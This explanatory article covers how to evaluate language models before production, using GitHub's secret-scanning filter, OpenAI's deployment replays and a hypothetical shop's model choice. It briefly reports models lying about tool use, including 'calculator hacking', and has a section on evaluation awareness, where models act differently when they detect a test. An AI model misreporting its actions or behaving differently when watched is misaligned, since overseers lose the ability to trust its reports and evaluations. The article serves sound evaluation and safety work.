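GitHub scans its customers' code for passwords and access keys left there by mistake. Many strings only look like credentials, and every false alarm wastes a developer's time. In 2026 GitHub tested whether a language model could remove the false alarms.

The first published result, in GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, was a 75.76 percent cut in false alerts, against a target of 65 percent. GitHub measured this on alerts that customers had confirmed were false. A set of only false alerts can't show whether the filter also hides real secrets, because a filter that removed every alert would score 100 percent. GitHub wrote that detection remained strong but gave no figure.

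The fuller account, GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* by Mariko Wakabayashi and Zixiao Chen, came out in August 2026. It starts with the decision, which was whether the filter could cut false alarms and still be safe to use. Hiding a real credential can do far more harm than showing a developer one alert too many, so fewer false alarms could not make up for too large a drop in recall, the share of real secrets the system catches. A version could go forward only if its recall fell by no more than a limit set in advance and it met limits on speed, cost and reliability. Among the versions that met all of these, GitHub chose the one that removed the most false alarms.

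GitHub couldn't label an alert false simply because a developer had closed it. The developer might have replaced a leaked password, accepted the risk, or just wanted to clear an alert that was blocking other work. In the first case the alert was correct, and counting it as a false alarm would have rewarded the filter for hiding a real secret. GitHub therefore reviewed important or ambiguous cases by hand, using an LLM judge to help find them.

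The engineers also kept other strings in the test files that the model could confuse with the flagged one. A file might contain the flagged string near a variable called `example_token`, and the model would sometimes give a plausible explanation of the wrong string. A test with one candidate per example would have missed this error. The engineers sorted failures by cause, changed one major thing at a time and reran the whole test after each change. The final version removed 95 percent of the false alarms in the offline dataset and stayed within the recall limit, so GitHub moved on to online experiments.

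GitHub didn't publish the size of the dataset, the recall figure, the limit or the results of the online experiments. The missing recall figure matters most. Suppose there are 600 false alerts and 400 real ones. A filter that removes 95 percent of the false alerts leaves 30. If it also hides 8 real alerts, 93 percent of the remaining alerts are real. If it hides 40, 92 percent are real. Developers would hardly notice that difference, but 32 more leaked credentials would go unreported.

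In October GitHub replaced its LLM pipeline for this kind of scanning with a small classifier it had trained itself. It isn't clear whether the replaced pipeline was the one in the August account. The median scan time fell by 86 percent (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026, *GitHub’s model for secret detection*), and the cost of running the model fell by more than 98 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*). The classifier was fast enough to check code before GitHub accepted it, so it could stop a leak instead of only reporting it. GitHub set the classifier's thresholds offline, then checked them on traffic resembling real use before the rollout.

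### Offline, shadow and A/B tests

GitHub tests on a stored dataset first and on live traffic later. This sequence is common because each kind of test makes up for a weakness in another.

| | Offline test | Shadow test | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Hours, once the tasks exist | Days or weeks of traffic | Days to months, depending on the size of the difference |
| **Repeatability** | High, since every version gets the same tasks | Lower, since each day's requests are new | Lowest, since customers and conditions keep changing |
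| **Risk to users** | None | None, if the candidate's tools can't take real actions | Some customers get the worse version |
| **Realism** | Stored requests and restored records | Live requests, but customers never see the replies | Real customers reacting to real replies |

Offline test scores vary between runs more than engineers expect. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that at Airbnb, the same LLM judge's scores moved by about 1 percent between runs on the same data, while the real differences between versions were 1 to 3 percent. The team now saves every verdict and reuses it when the same answer recurs, which works well because more than half of the answers from different candidates were identical. This makes comparisons repeatable, but it also carries any wrong verdict into later runs. Before each release, Airbnb also sends a small set of requests through the entire production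 system, with extra cases from rare languages and past incidents. This catches faults between components, such as a step that cuts off a field the model needed.

A shadow test is good at finding rare errors because it can cover thousands of live requests without harming anyone. It is poor at testing conversations because the customer's second message responds to what staff wrote. The engineers can therefore judge only the candidate model's next reply, not how the customer would have responded to it.

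An A/B test shows what customers do, but small differences take a long time to detect. If B really resolves 60 percent of disputes and A 40 percent, a test with about 100 disputes for each model, or about three days of the shop's traffic, would detect the difference 80 percent of the time. Detecting the half-point difference in overall solve rate would take about 206,000 requests, or ten months of traffic. The shop should randomize by customer rather than by message, so that nobody switches models in the middle of a dispute.

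Choosing the outcome to measure in an A/B test takes as much thought as designing a grader. Suppose the shop counts a dispute as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. Some of those customers will be satisfied, but others will have given up and asked their bank for the money. GitHub's closed alerts had the same ambiguity.

### Checking the set's predictions

A team can test its own evaluation set by writing down what the set predicts before each release and comparing it with what happens.

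OpenAI has done this on a large scale. Its researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the older model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, the same graders repeat the count on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that, for behaviours whose real rate had changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual test, which is made of prompts that had caused trouble before.

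The size of the change was harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, and the real rate was 35.2. Over all 20 behaviours, the replays did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, they beat that assumption on 8.

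The shop also needs to compare its private set's predictions with a forecast that nothing will change, because a set can look predictive and still do no better than that forecast. Suppose the shop releases five changes in its first year and runs an A/B test of each. The predicted result is the change in the solve rate on the private set, and the observed result is the change in the share of customers who don't write again within a week.

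| Release | Predicted change, in points | Observed change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| New refund instructions | +6 | +3 |
| Newer version of the model | +4 | +2 |
| Shorter replies | +2 | −1 |
| Parcel-tracking tool | +8 | +5 |
| Rewritten returns policy | +5 | +1 |

The evaluation set predicted the direction of change correctly in four of five cases, but random guessing would get at least four right 19 percent of the time. Its predictions were off by 3 points on average, while always predicting no change would have been off by only 2.4. It did rank the five changes in nearly the right order, with one of ten pairs reversed. The set was decent for choosing which change to make first, but poor for estimating how much customers would benefit.

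In total, the set predicted 25 points of improvement, but the shop's actual improvement was 10. Some of the excess probably comes from the winner's curse, and predictions from the sealed tasks should overshoot by less. The engineers could also multiply future predictions by 0.4, but they would need to test that factor on the next few releases because it was fitted to these five.

### When the requests or the model change

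A prediction can become wrong within months if customers start asking for different things. If disputes grow from 10 to 20 percent of the shop's traffic and order-status requests shrink from 60 to 50, A's expected solve rate falls from 79 to 74 percent and B's from 79.5 to 77. The engineers can recalculate these rates in a minute without running either model. New kinds of request, such as questions about a subscription the shop has just launched, need new evaluation tasks.

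Williams and colleagues separated the errors caused by older conversations from those caused by an unrealistic replay, and found that the older conversations caused less error than they had expected. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Much of the error came from tools, such as web search, that gave different results in the replay than in real use. A shop that tests with a copy of its order database should check that the copy behaves like the original, including when it is slow or returns an error.

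The provider can also update the model behind a name or withdraw it. The shop should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, and rerun the same 200 tasks every month. If results vary as much between runs as in *WatchPoint*, the score will often move by 2 or 3 points even when nothing has changed. A difference of more than about 5 points is worth investigating. The engineers should check their own changes first, since extra tools alone raised solve rates on Meta's Harvest set.

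### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and answer differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how this can distort a result in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences.

According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a model can recognize a test from multiple-choice questions, stiff and formal wording, or well-known benchmarks that it remembers from training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, though this doesn't prove that they act on the difference. The same study mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment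 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

Tests built from real prompts are much harder for models to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and almost 100 percent of traditional tests such as SWE-bench. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute collected its own staff's Claude Code sessions to check whether its scenarios looked like real work. Some tasks may always look like tests, according to the paper, because nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work.

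Most of this research is about safety, and there is little reason to expect a model to treat a question about a parcel differently in a test. That is more plausible for a refund request if the customer is called "Test User" and the order number is 12345. The engineers can mix the shop's tasks with recent live conversations and ask each model which ones are tests. If a model picks out 40 percent of the tasks and 5 percent of the live conversations, the engineers should find out what gives the tasks away. This check is more likely to overstate the problem than understate it, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one otherwise.

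### The shop's decision

The engineers follow GitHub's pattern of setting limits first and then choosing the best candidate within them. They write the rule before the shadow test starts.

1. *Serious errors.* A model is out unless the shop can be 95 percent confident that it would refund the wrong person, or reveal someone else's address, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 refund requests.
2. *Speed.* At least 95 percent of replies must arrive within ten seconds.
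3. *Quality.* A model must solve at least 80 percent of the order-status tasks, since that is what most customers ask about.
4. *Cost.* Among the models that remain, the shop takes the one with the lowest expected cost of fees and failures together.

The 200 tasks are too few to show whether the first condition is met. A model that makes no serious errors on the 60 refund tasks could still make them in 5 percent of cases, or about 290 a month. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 refund requests without a serious error, which a shadow test collects in two weeks.

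Suppose both models reply fast enough and A makes no serious errors in the shadow test, but B twice tries to refund the wrong customer. The rule excludes B. The engineers could buy A, but they could also make the refund tool reject any payment unless the order belongs to the customer who is writing, which is more dependable than either model's judgement. They add this check and run B on two more weeks of new requests, because they have now fitted the harness to the first batch. This time B makes no serious errors.

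Both models meet the quality condition, with 90 percent for A and 85 for B, so the choice comes down to cost.

| Per 100 requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of failures | $231.00 | $166.50 |
| Model fees | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| **Total** | $235.00 | $167.50 |

B would save $13,500 a month. Even if customers saw only 40% of the predicted difference in failures, as in the invented log for the shop, B would save $5,760.

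The shop gives B to 5 percent of customers for a week, with a switch that returns them to staff at the first serious error. If that goes well, B gets 90 percent of requests and A gets 10 percent for two weeks. Keeping A in use costs about $675 more than using B for everything, if the predictions are right, and gives A about 100 disputes. With that many, the shop would detect a 20-point difference in the share of disputes resolved about 97 percent of the time, but would usually miss an 8-point difference.

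If B resolves no more disputes than A in live use, the 60 dispute tasks were a poor sample of real disputes, and the engineers should replace them. The shop would still keep B because its lower fees and small advantage on refunds would save $7.50 per 100 requests.
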